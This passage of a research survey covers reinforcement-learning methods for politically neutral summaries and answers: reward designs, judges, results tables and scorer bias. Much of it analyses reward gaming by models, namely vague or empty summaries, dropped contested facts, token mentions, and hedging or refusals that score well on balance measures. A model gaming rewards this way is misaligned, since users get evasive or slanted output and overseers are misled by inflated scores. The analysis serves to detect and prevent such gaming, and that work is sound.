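Despite its name, the second measure averages helpfulness across the two sides rather than comparing them. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score 50%, the same as one that half-helped both.

The pairs are used only in the test, and during training the judge scores one answer at a time. The researchers took topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and kept about 500 that divide left from right in American or Western politics. Half of the 1,000 training prompts are open requests of the form "Tell me about [topic]". For each of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two anchor responses in advance. The researchers told it to write one as a secret left-wing activist and the other as a secret right-wing activist, while seeming neutral and making no false claims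 in either.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the training judge. It received the two anchors, the new answer and a list of 38 political manipulation techniques, such as burying an inconvenient fact in the middle of a paragraph or writing that one side "noted" something while the other "claimed" it. It placed the answer on a scale from 1 (as left-wing as the left anchor) to 5 (as right-wing as the right anchor), with 3 as the balanced midpoint. This is a version of the midpoint target with a separate scale for each topic, but a lopsided pair of anchors would move the midpoint.

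The judge also gave these answers a helpfulness score from 0 to 2. A separate table converted both scores into points, and the reward was the product of the two:

| Position between the anchors | No real evaluation, or broken text (0) | Some substance, empty conclusion (1) | Specific evidence and a real conclusion (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (3) | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Somewhat left or right (2 or 4) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
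| Strongly left or right (1 or 5) | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Phan and colleagues multiply the points instead of adding them as PoCa does, so balance cannot make up for a complete lack of substance. If they had added the points, a balanced answer with no substance would have earned 4, as much as a substantive answer with a strong slant. With multiplication, the answer with no substance earns nothing. The scoring still allows some slant, because a substantive answer that leans somewhat to one side earns more (6) than a balanced one with an empty conclusion (4).

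The other 500 prompts ask for one side of an argument, in the form "Tell me how good" or "how bad" a left-wing or right-wing position is. The judge scores these answers only for helpfulness, from 0 to 5, which becomes a reward between −4 and 2. An outright refusal gets −2. A well-supported argument gets 1, or 2 if it also takes account of strong objections in a measured tone. Using both kinds of prompt discourages the model from hedging every answer, which the first kind alone would reward, and from going along with whatever the user wants, which the second kind alone would reward.

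The two kinds of reward have very different ranges, 0 to 12 and −4 to 2. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which puts them on a similar scale. Dr. GRPO removes that step, so using it would mean rescaling the rewards by hand, since the open requests might otherwise dominate the training.

### Results of Political Consistency Training

The researchers trained only a small set of parameters added to Qwen3-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They used GPT-5.5 as the evaluator so that the judge used in training would not also grade the trained model. The other models in the table were current in the spring of 2026.

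| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The gains are large and came from only about 1,000 prompts. But a sentiment score of 61.5% does not mean 61.5% of the pairs were free of bias. If slight bias earns half marks, a model that showed slight bias in every pair would score 50%.

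The comparison with commercial models also somewhat favours the trained model, because one of the five test phrasings is the "Tell me how good" request it was trained on. This cannot explain much of the improvement, since its helpfulness score was at least 92% for every phrasing. On a separate set of paired requests that Anthropic had published, with quite different wording, Qwen3-14B's even-handedness score rose from 82% to 98%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90%.

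A model can learn to score well with one particular judge, so Phan and colleagues repeated the main evaluation with three others. The trained model beat the other models with every judge, and its sentiment consistency ranged from 45.2% with DeepSeek V4 Pro to 61.5% with GPT-5.5. With Gemini, the judge used in training, it was 56.6%. This is reassuring, but all four judges followed the same written criteria, and readers might have applied different ones.

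Training also changed which policies the model favoured when it had to choose between two proposals. On a left-right scale with Joe Biden at −9.4 and Donald Trump at 9.7, the model moved from −8.1 to −5.0. Phan and colleagues note that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the position most people agree on.

They found that a stronger training judge reduced bias more. They compared the trained model with untrained models and with one that had a system prompt asking for even-handedness. These comparisons do not show whether the LLM judge worked better than a bias classifier would have on the same prompts.

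### A reward model trained on 300 rated answers

In *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues at Google tried a method between a classifier and an LLM judge. They gave a language model examples of good and bad answers instead of written criteria. Four writers produced 300 answers, some neutral and some deliberately one-sided, to questions about controversial topics. Three to five annotators rated each answer from 0 to 5 for neutrality, informativeness and style.

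The researchers used all 300 ratings to train a reward model, a version of Google's PaLM 2 with about four million adjustable parameters. They then fine-tuned a second copy of PaLM 2 on the 132 best answers and improved it by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores. For the final test, a Gemini 1.5 judge with written instructions labelled answers to 1,190 new questions. The judge had agreed with the human labels on 95% of the original 300 answers.

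Reinforcement learning raised the share of answers judged neutral to 99.08%, from 97.06% with fine-tuning alone, the strongest alternative. Fine-tuning had left little room for improvement on this measure, and the gains in quality were bigger. The share of answers with supporting details rose from 60.25% to 85.21%, and the share that avoided oversimplifying rose from 68.74% to 91.43%. The model did equally well on 30 topics that were not in its training data.

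Reinforcement learning worked much less well without the fine-tuning stage. Only 83.6% of answers on familiar topics were neutral. Sampling ten answers from the original model and keeping the one with the highest reward did better, at 87.1%, without any reinforcement learning. The reward model's scores could identify good answers, but training on those scores could not replace fine-tuning on example answers.

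Hoffmann and colleagues excluded topics on which there is a scientific consensus, and under their definition of neutrality a widespread moral view can carry as much weight as a quantitative study. Like the survey by Stray and colleagues, the experiment therefore avoids the problem of false balance through its choice of questions.

### What developers disclose

In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says it has used reinforcement learning to train Claude for political even-handedness since early 2024. The training rewards responses that come closer to a set of written character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is to explain different perspectives rather than defend only one side's positions. Anthropic does not say in the post what produces the reward, how much weight these traits have or how Claude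 would behave without them.

Anthropic tested models for political even-handedness using 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. These scores were close to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Grok 4 (96%) and above those of GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%). The Claude models also had a system prompt asking for even-handedness, so their scores do not isolate the effect of training.

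Anthropic also found that Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. A consistent judge gives a steadier reward. But two models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that either is right.

OpenAI has published an evaluation but not a training method. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked from five political angles ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 grades the answers on five kinds of bias:

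- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another
- refusing political questions without good reason

OpenAI reports that GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than their predecessors, and that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. The second figure is low partly because few conversations are about politics. The company says it wants to use realistic questions to train its models as well as test them, but does not say whether it uses the grader's scores as a reward. The evaluation leaves out web search, where ChatGPT selects and condenses outside sources, so it does not test the behaviour most like news summarisation.

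Developers also have commercial reasons to show that their models are neutral. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". It named diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as a threat to reliable AI, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*. Anthropic began this training more than a year before the order, so the order cannot be why it started, but it gives every company that sells to the government a reason to publish favourable measurements.

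### Adapting the method to summaries

GRPO would need no changes to train a summariser. The model would write several summaries of the same articles, and each summary's reward would be compared only with the rewards of the others.

Most of the 38 manipulation techniques apply to summaries too, including cherry-picking, loaded verbs and false balance. But the judge would also need to read the source articles, because it can't tell from a summary alone what was left out. That would take a lot of computation. With three 1,000-word articles and four summaries scored separately, the judge would have to read about 12,000 words of source text for each group.

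The anchors could be two summaries of the same articles, one slanted left and one slanted right, using only facts from the articles. This should work well for balanced sets like those in NeuS. But if every article leaned left, a writer might be unable to produce a convincing right-wing anchor without inventing material. For the proportional target, the judge could place both the articles and the summary between the anchors and reward a close match. It would need a finer scale than whole numbers from 1 to 5, because the four minimum-wage articles had an average polarity of 0.35, which corresponds to 2.4 on that scale.

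The helpfulness score would need to be replaced, because it rewards answers that reach a verdict, while a news summary should report other people's verdicts without adding its own. A summary that accurately reported the minimum-wage vote and both forecasts would probably score 0 for helpfulness, and because the scores are multiplied, its whole reward would then be 0. A better second score would measure whether the summary covers the articles' main points and whether the articles support each of its claims. Multiplying by that score would still prevent a balanced but nearly empty summary from earning a high reward.

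The summariser should probably also learn from good examples first, as PoCa did from the AllSides experts and PaLM 2 did from its 132 best answers. A few hundred rated summaries might then be enough to train a reward model like Google's. Rating summaries would take longer than rating answers, because each annotator would also have to read the articles.

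## How a model can earn the reward without becoming neutral

Training makes a summariser better at raising its reward, but the reward is only a stand-in for neutrality. Reward gaming means raising the measured reward without achieving what the designers wanted. The model doesn't have to plan this, because training makes an evasive way of writing more common if it happens to score well.

### A nearly empty summary

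The earlier training example compared two summaries of four articles about a minimum-wage vote. The articles' average polarity was 0.35. Summary A focused on the feared job losses, while summary B mostly covered the expected rise in pay and mentioned the job losses briefly. A third summary, C, might read, "The senate voted on the minimum wage, and several groups responded." It tells readers almost nothing, but the classifier could still score it 0.35, the same as the articles' average. As before, the scores are invented.

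| | Summary A | Summary B | Summary C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the inputs | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Similarity reward | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Fluency reward | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Total, polarity weight 1 | 1.50 | 1.60 | 1.15 |
| Total, polarity weight 5 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 1.15 |
| Total, polarity weight 20 | −3.25 | 0.65 | 1.15 |

If α is the polarity weight and the other weights stay at 1, B earns 1.65 − 0.05α and C always earns 1.15. C earns more than A when α is above 2.4, and more than both A and B when α is above 10.

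These thresholds fall if content counts for less. With PoCa's weights for similarity (0.5) and fluency (0.2), C would overtake A at a polarity weight of 1.2 and B at 5. PoCa's actual polarity weight was 1, so B would score highest at 0.49, followed by A at 0.34 and C at 0.29. An informative summary with a slant would therefore score only slightly higher than an almost empty one.

The classifier would probably score such a bland sentence closer to 0.5 than to 0.35. Under the midpoint target, C would then earn nearly the full polarity reward on every story. Under the proportional target, its score would be 0.15 away from the scores of these four articles, and it would earn less total reward than B at any polarity weight.

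The balanced NeuS triplets offer less protection. If the classifier scores the left and right articles correctly, the average score of the three articles is within 0.17 of 0.5, so a summariser whose every output scored 0.5 would have an average distance of at most 0.17, and possibly much less. PoCa's average distance was 0.139, so the polarity measure alone could not distinguish PoCa from a summariser that wrote only bland text.

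### Likely shortcuts in political summaries

An almost empty summary is the crudest shortcut. The table lists five, with examples from the minimum-wage story.

| Shortcut | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | "The senate acted on wages." | Observed in other tasks |
| Dropping contested facts | Reports the vote but neither forecast | Inferred, with a parallel in summaries of users |
| Hedging | "The effects are complex and remain uncertain." | Reported for political questions, without figures |
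| Token mention of the other side | Five sentences on higher pay, then "Some disagree." | Inferred, though judges do reward partial coverage |
| Wording that the classifier reads as neutral | Calm phrases around a one-sided choice of facts | Inferred, with a parallel in legal answers |

Lei and colleagues did not check PoCa's political summaries for these shortcuts, so the evidence comes from other kinds of text.

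If polarity is all that is rewarded, a model can earn the reward by writing vague summaries, because the reward doesn't depend on how much information a summary contains. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same weakness in models that had to explain a decision about a piece of content and then give a label. The reward depended only on the label. During training, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some had no meaningful content.

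*Dropping contested facts.* *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to summarise information about users from several sources. One version of the reward was the probability that a predictor gave to the correct label. The summaries came to focus on users' activities, which affected that probability most, and included little from the other sources. A political reward would probably have the opposite effect, leading the model to leave out the details that most affect the classifier. If a forecast of job losses raises the probability that the classifier labels a summary conservative, the model can bring the score back towards the midpoint just by leaving the forecast out.

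*Token mentions.* In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used LLM judges to check medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. They collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge accepted that an answer met a criterion and three stronger models all disagreed. In 36% of these, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some of them. A judge with this weakness might accept "Some disagree" as coverage of the restaurant association's forecast. The closing line about blisters in PoCa's hiking-boot summary also suggests how far one sentence can move a score. That line fairly reflected the reviews, but a political summary might get a similar change in score from a closing line that doesn't explain what the critics said.

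A summariser could learn the calm style that a classifier associates with centrist outlets and still choose facts that favour one side. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a similar problem in a model trained to answer legal questions. Its answers came to look more like a lawyer's work, gaining citations and legal jargon and growing by an average of 86 words, but its accuracy on 320 test examples fell by 43 percentage points.

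### What PoCa's tests show

Lei and colleagues tested the effect of each part of PoCa's reward by adding the parts one at a time. They did this only on product reviews, where polarity runs from negative to positive. The polarity error in the table is the root mean squared distance between the summary's score and the reviews' average score.

| Version | Polarity error | Rouge-1 | Rouge-2 | Rouge-L |
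|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base summariser | 0.2154 | 29.23 | 5.64 | 17.19 |
| Polarity reward only | 0.1545 | 25.24 | 4.70 | 15.71 |
| Polarity and similarity | 0.1839 | 28.13 | 5.22 | 16.68 |
| Polarity, similarity and fluency | 0.1824 | 28.44 | 5.12 | 16.96 |

The polarity reward alone cut the error by 28%, but it also lowered Rouge-1 by four points, meaning the summaries shared less wording with the human-written ones. Adding the other two rewards restored about 80% of the lost Rouge-1 but undid almost half of the improvement in polarity.

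This is what we would expect if the summariser were gaming the reward, but it isn't proof. When trained with only the polarity reward, the summariser matched the reviews' polarity more closely than the human-written summaries did (their error was 0.1794). It may have done so partly by dropping content that people thought worth including. But a summary can also lose Rouge points by making the same points in different words, and Lei and colleagues do not print any summaries from this version.

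Lei and colleagues also describe only one polarity classifier for each task, and they appear to have used it both to give the reward and to measure the result. If PoCa learned to exploit an error in the political classifier, the same error would improve its test score. The 14% reduction in distance on political news therefore shows that training improved the score used as the reward. A similar reduction measured with a second classifier, trained on different outlets, would be stronger evidence of better balance.

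Human raters did find an improvement on product reviews. Four specialists in natural language processing compared summaries with the reviews without knowing which system had written each summary. The average gap in polarity between summary and reviews was 0.35 for PoCa and 0.45 for the base summariser, where 0 is a perfect match. PoCa also scored higher on avoiding invented content (0.95 compared with 0.85). These results make it less likely that the gains on reviews came only from gaming the reward.

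Nobody rated the political summaries in this way. Their Rouge scores hardly changed, so they probably did not become as empty as summary C, but Rouge would not detect a perfunctory mention or a shift to wording that the classifier favours.

### Caution and agreement as shortcuts

Models that answer political questions can also look consistent without being balanced. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* describes two ways to do this, and each would earn a high score on one of the paper's two measures:

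- A uniformly cautious model hedges, moralises and avoids conclusions on every subject. Its answers about socialism and capitalism are equally evasive, so it scores well on sentiment consistency but badly on helpfulness.
- An uncritical model argues for whatever the prompt asks. It scores well on helpfulness, but each answer may manipulate the reader towards the side that the prompt favoured.

Phan and colleagues say that training on either reward alone leads to the corresponding shortcut, but they give no results for models trained that way. Their tests of existing models show that one model can score higher than another on one measure and lower on the other. Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, scored 48.6% for sentiment consistency, above every newer Claude model in the comparison, but only 24.4% for helpfulness. OpenAI's o3 scored 34.7% for sentiment consistency and 87.2% for helpfulness.

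Their instructions warn the training judge about two forms of evasion. "Encyclopedia prose" is short and generic, and avoids bias by saying almost nothing. "Verdict avoidance" is a long list of facts about both sides that ends with an empty remark, such as that the subject is still much debated. Encyclopedia prose would also be a fault in a news summary, but avoiding a verdict usually would not.

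A summariser could also show a form of uncritical agreement by repeating the framing of whatever article it receives. The source-stance target rewards this, even when the framing comes from one loaded headline rather than the article's argument.

A judge can miss evasive answers even when its instructions ask for a fair comparison. To check its Claude grader, Anthropic used GPT-5 to regrade answers to a sample of 250 prompts. The results differed most for Llama 4. Anthropic's researchers read the answers and found that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed although one answer had not engaged with the request and said only, for example, that the issue is complex and people see it differently. GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was much more persuasive. Claude marked both kinds of pair as uneven.

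Anthropic does not report how often this happened, and the two graders usually agreed in its main comparison. But agreement on ordinary answers is only weak evidence that a judge will be reliable in training. If the judge gives non-answers full marks, a model can learn to write many more of them, which would increase the share of answers the judge gets wrong.

### Training against a reward for too long

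Researchers saw this problem in summarisation before PoCa. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. They had people compare pairs of summaries, trained a reward model to predict which one people would prefer, and used reinforcement learning to train the summariser to write summaries that the reward model scored higher.

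To test how far they could optimise against an early version of the reward model, the researchers trained several summarisers on it, letting some move much further from the starting model than others. People liked the summaries more after light training, but liked them less as training went further, even though the predicted preference kept rising. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. This is over-optimisation, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes as a score that keeps improving while quality stalls and then declines.

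Stiennon and colleagues found that Rouge also became less useful as summarisers improved. It matched people's choices about 57% of the time for summaries from models trained only by imitation, but about 50% of the time, no better than chance, for summaries from the model trained on human feedback. PoCa's steady Rouge scores are therefore weak evidence that its summaries kept their quality.

LLM judges haven't removed the problem. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. In a similar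 experiment on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

The difference between the two judges' scores would not by itself prove gaming, because one judge may simply be stricter. But a judge that is always stricter by the same amount would give a parallel curve, not one that falls while the other rises. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the idea as

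judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Gaming occurs when training raises the average of the bias term, so a bias that is the same for every output gives training nothing to exploit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point and adds that, under a flawed reward, quality can rise and then fall, improve throughout, or decline from the start. The outcome depends on whether the scorer's errors favour outputs that the model can easily learn to write, as they do when a political classifier gives bland text a score near 0.5.

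### Limiting how far the model can move

A KL penalty makes it costly for the summariser to move away from its starting model. Stiennon and colleagues used one partly to keep summaries similar to those the reward model had seen in its own training. They replaced the reward r(x, y) with

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_start(y | x)]

where π is the probability that the summariser gives to summary y, π_start is the starting model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the known solution for the model that maximises this on average. Its probability for each summary is proportional to

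π_start(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

With a polarity weight of 20, summary C earns 0.50 more reward than summary B. Suppose the starting model is 1,000 times less likely to write C than B. With a penalty strength of β = 0.1, the extra reward multiplies C's relative probability by e^5, or about 148, so C is still about seven times less likely than B. With β = 0.05, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000, and C becomes about 22 times more likely than B. The penalty protects against gaming only if it is strong enough for the size of the flaw in the reward, and researchers don't know that size in advance.

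A strong penalty also limits useful changes. At a polarity weight of 1, B's reward is only 0.10 higher than A's. If both start out equally likely, training with β = 0.1 can raise B's share of their combined probability to at most 73%.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested this defence on a task close to summarising several documents. Models wrote long answers to questions using passages from a search. The reward was the percentage of sentences that a checking model judged the passages to support. A sentence copied from a passage almost always passes, so copying was an easy way to raise the reward. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B. "Vacuous" sentences are those the checking model would accept given only the question, such as "The song was released." Exact match measures how often the expected short answers appear.

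| Measure | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with KL penalty | GRPO with copying penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 87.1% | 98.9% | 92.3% | 92.0% |
| Copied text | 38.8% | 72.8% | 39.2% | 11.8% |
| Words per answer | 73.5 | 13.7 | 60.0 | 36.9 |
| Vacuous sentences | 21.5% | 18.1% | 28.5% | 67.4% |
| Refusals | 6.1% | 0.0% | 14.7% | 64.5% |
| Exact match | 45.5% | 27.6% | 41.8% | 20.2% |

Without a defence against gaming the reward, the model copied more and its answers shrank to about 14 words. The KL penalty stopped the extra copying and preserved most of the length, but refusals more than doubled and more sentences were vacuous. Penalising copying directly was worse overall because the model then refused to answer most questions. The KL penalty looks useful here, but it only reduced the gaming.

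### Rewarding content as well as balance

PoCa's similarity reward guards more directly against empty summaries, and its tests on reviews suggest it works to some extent. But it could encourage copying, as the support reward did for Pham and colleagues. A summariser might copy sentences from the articles to increase similarity, choosing ones that produce the right polarity score. The summary would then have content taken from the articles, but it could still leave out the most important argument on one side.

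Penalising each new fault may only replace it with another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a Llama model with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither side effect occurred without the penalty. The researchers then reviewed 30 published methods for correcting a bias in a reward and found that none had been shown to remove the bias rather than shift it elsewhere. They recommend testing a correction on what the model writes after training and tracking several features. For a political summariser, these could include length, hedging, the amount of copied text and the share of each side's main arguments that the summary covers.

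Pham and colleagues had more success with a reward for individual sentences. A sentence earned credit only if the model had written it rather than copied it, it added information beyond the question, and the passages supported it. Across four models and five collections of questions, this cut the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported ones by 46%. This reward would suit the factual part of a summariser's reward. It is harder to apply to political balance, because a sentence that reports only the union's forecast is acceptable if the next one reports the restaurant association's.

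Multiplying the parts of the reward, as Political Consistency Training does, makes it harder to trade content for balance. Suppose the reward for the minimum-wage summaries were

(1 − distance) × similarity × fluency

A would earn 0.57, B 0.63 and C only 0.19. C's perfect polarity could not make up for its lack of content.

The exact values still matter. In Political Consistency Training, a balanced answer with an empty conclusion earns slightly more than a substantive one with a strong slant (4 points to 3). If a model's sampled answers include only these two kinds, GRPO will make the empty one more likely. An answer that is both substantive and balanced, as intended, earns far more, but training can reinforce it only once the model starts writing it, so training on good examples first should reduce this risk. Multiplying the scores also can't penalise a fault that none of them measures.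 If C were a fluent summary that repeated most of the articles' words but left out the restaurant association, it could do well on all three scores.

Yang and colleagues tried making the reward less predictable. At each training step, they ignored a random 30% or 50% of the judge's criteria, using the same selection for all answers to a prompt. On science questions, ignoring half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. But that score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the change. The method could work with a judge that checks many separate signs of political bias, but it cannot help when the reward is a single classifier's score.

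### Using a separate judge

A judge that plays no part in training can reveal gaming that the training judge misses. Political Consistency Training used separate judges for training and evaluation, which is a clear improvement on using one classifier for both. But the judges shared the same written criteria, so they could all miss something the criteria leave out.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested both parts of this problem by training models with either a weak or a strong judge. At intervals during training, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied and had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check them. On medical questions, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The stronger judge greatly reduced gaming but did not eliminate it.

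Even the strong judge did not guarantee better answers. Judges given the list of criteria preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the model from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and less concise. The criteria mostly checked whether certain content was present, and largely did not penalise these other faults. An evaluation of political summaries should therefore include some judges who compare the summaries with the articles without seeing the criteria used in training.

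A separate judge is mainly useful for deciding when to stop training or which earlier version of the model to keep, because it does not change the reward. If researchers repeatedly use it to choose between versions, they will gradually select for its errors too, so they need another judge for the final test.

### Asking people

Human judgements are the most direct check, and they have tended to show smaller improvements than classifiers do. In the GPT-2 experiment, for example, readers noticed much less improvement than the classifier measured. The two scales are not directly comparable, but the difference is a good reason not to accept a classifier's figure without checking it.

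People can also reward the wrong thing. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which hired raters thought the summaries were good but the researchers thought they were poor. In response, they trained their raters, answered their questions and checked their work. Raters then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). The raters judged each summary by how well it would inform someone who could not read the original post, a standard that summary C would clearly fail.

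This took raters thousands of hours, even though the posts were much shorter than a set of three news articles. People can therefore check only a sample of a political summariser's output, and they need to read the articles to notice what a summary has left out. Raters who see only the summary may well approve one that sounds calm and fair because it omits everything in dispute.

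## How the classifier's own political bias passes into the summaries

If the scorer (the classifier, LLM judge or reward model that supplies the score) has its own political lean, training moves summaries away from the intended political position. This can happen even when the summaries are informative and well written and the summariser isn't gaming the reward.

### Where a lean enters a scorer

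People label the classifier's training texts, and their politics can affect what they see as slanted. *EVINCE* (2024) describes a 2016 study by Budak and colleagues in which Republican annotators often thought coverage of Republican scandals was negatively biased, while Democratic annotators thought it was neutral. A classifier trained mainly on one group's labels would learn that group's idea of neutral. However, *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found no evidence that crowd workers' politics affected how truthful they judged statements by Australian politicians to be, although the workers did overrate statements from the Australian Labor Party. Some workers may have known too little about Australian parties to take sides.

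Annotators' ratings also depend on the definition of bias they are given. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) compared three standard definitions of linguistic bias, based on word choice, grammar that shifts responsibility, and demeaning labels. Average bias ratings for the same 300 articles differed significantly between the definitions, even after accounting for the annotators' political orientation. Recruiting annotators from both parties therefore doesn't remove the effect of the definition.

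Researchers also have to decide what counts as "centre", and a neutral text is not necessarily in the political middle. *Large Means Left* (2025) tested language models on the Wahl-O-Mat, a German quiz that matches voters to parties, and found that neutral answers tended to match particular parties rather than a centrist position. A classifier that uses only the American categories "liberal" and "conservative" cannot place a summary of German politics well. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tests whether models can classify party positions correctly, and compares the models' own answers with the values of the German constitution rather than with a party scale.

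A classifier may also be biased before it is trained on any labels, because it usually starts as a language model trained on large amounts of text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open model families. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.7 to 6.3. The models' stances correlated strongly with those in the data (r = 0.88), though the comparison covered only eight policy issues.

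Later training doesn't necessarily erase what a model learned from this text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked reward models to name the greatest thing ever in one word. Those built on Meta's Llama favoured words like "freedom", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words like "love". The researchers then trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical human preference data. The gap narrowed early in training but did not close, and largely removing it took about 100,000 comparisons or more. Freedom and love are not opposite ends of a left-right scale, so this is indirect evidence about politics, but it is still a reason for caution about reward models trained on very few examples, such as Google's neutrality model, which was trained on 300 rated answers.

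The preference data can also be unreliable. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed annotators who gave inconsistent answers, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Developers also choose who the annotators are. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that researchers usually prefer annotators with a minimum level of education, and that OpenAI selected people who often agreed with one another. Selecting for agreement makes the data more consistent, but it could also exclude applicants whose political views few other applicants share.

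### What a constant error does

Let t be a summary's true slant, from 0 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), and suppose the scorer always measures t + b. If b is positive, the scorer reads every text as more conservative than it is. Under the midpoint target, the polarity reward is

−|t + b − 0.5|

which is highest when t = 0.5 − b. This is why an error of 0.1 moved the summariser to 0.4 in the earlier example. The summaries end up on the opposite side of the centre from the scorer's error.

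In *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026), three LLM judges used a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left) to score a response written to be balanced. Their average score was 15.5, or about 0.42 on the scale used here, so b would be roughly −0.08. A summariser trained to the midpoint by these judges would settle near 0.58, which is right of centre, because the judges score balanced text as left-leaning. However, this estimate depends on a single response, which may actually have leaned left.

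GRPO compares summaries within a group, but this doesn't remove the classifier's error, b, because b changes each summary's distance from the target instead of adding the same amount to every reward. With b = 0.1, a summary at 0.5 gets a reward of −0.1 and one at 0.4 gets 0, so the worse summary scores higher.

The proportional target is safer because the scorer measures the articles as well. If its error is b_x on articles and b_y on summaries, the reward is highest when

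t_summary = t_articles + b_x − b_y

where t_articles is the articles' true average slant. Equal errors cancel, and otherwise the summary is off by the difference. The table applies this to the four minimum-wage articles, taking 0.35 as their true average.

| Target | Error on articles | Error on summaries | True slant with the highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | not used | 0.10 | 0.40 |
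| Proportional | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Proportional | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The problem in the last row is the realistic concern, because summaries are harder to score than articles. The same formula applies when the target is the source article's stance, with that one article in place of the average.

Equal representation depends on counting each side's sentences, so the important error is recognising one side more often than the other. Ceron and colleagues' classifier recognised 75% of right-leaning news articles but only 59% of left-leaning ones. If a sentence classifier had the same rates and made no other mistakes, a summary with equal counts would actually contain more left-leaning sentences than right-leaning ones. They would make up about 56% of its partisan content.

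These figures all show where the political reward alone is highest. A KL penalty or rewards for content may stop the summariser before it reaches that point.

### Errors tied to topics and people

A scorer can be wrong on every subject even if its average error is zero. Suppose it scores texts about tax as 0.1 too conservative and texts about climate as 0.1 too liberal. With equal numbers of each, the errors cancel out, but midpoint training would still move the tax summaries to 0.4 and the climate summaries to 0.6.

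The proportional target cancels such errors only if the summary triggers them as strongly as the articles do. If a classifier adds 0.12 to any text naming a certain senator, and one of the four minimum-wage articles names her, the articles' average score rises by 0.03, from 0.35 to 0.38. A summary with the correct slant of 0.35 then scores 0.47 if it names her and 0.35 if it doesn't. These scores are 0.09 and 0.03 away from the target of 0.38, so training favours leaving her out, even if she wrote the bill.

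### Reward models that favour left-leaning statements

Researchers might add a second reward model that scores general quality or truthfulness, to discourage errors in the summaries. That model could introduce a political preference even if the bias classifier were perfect.

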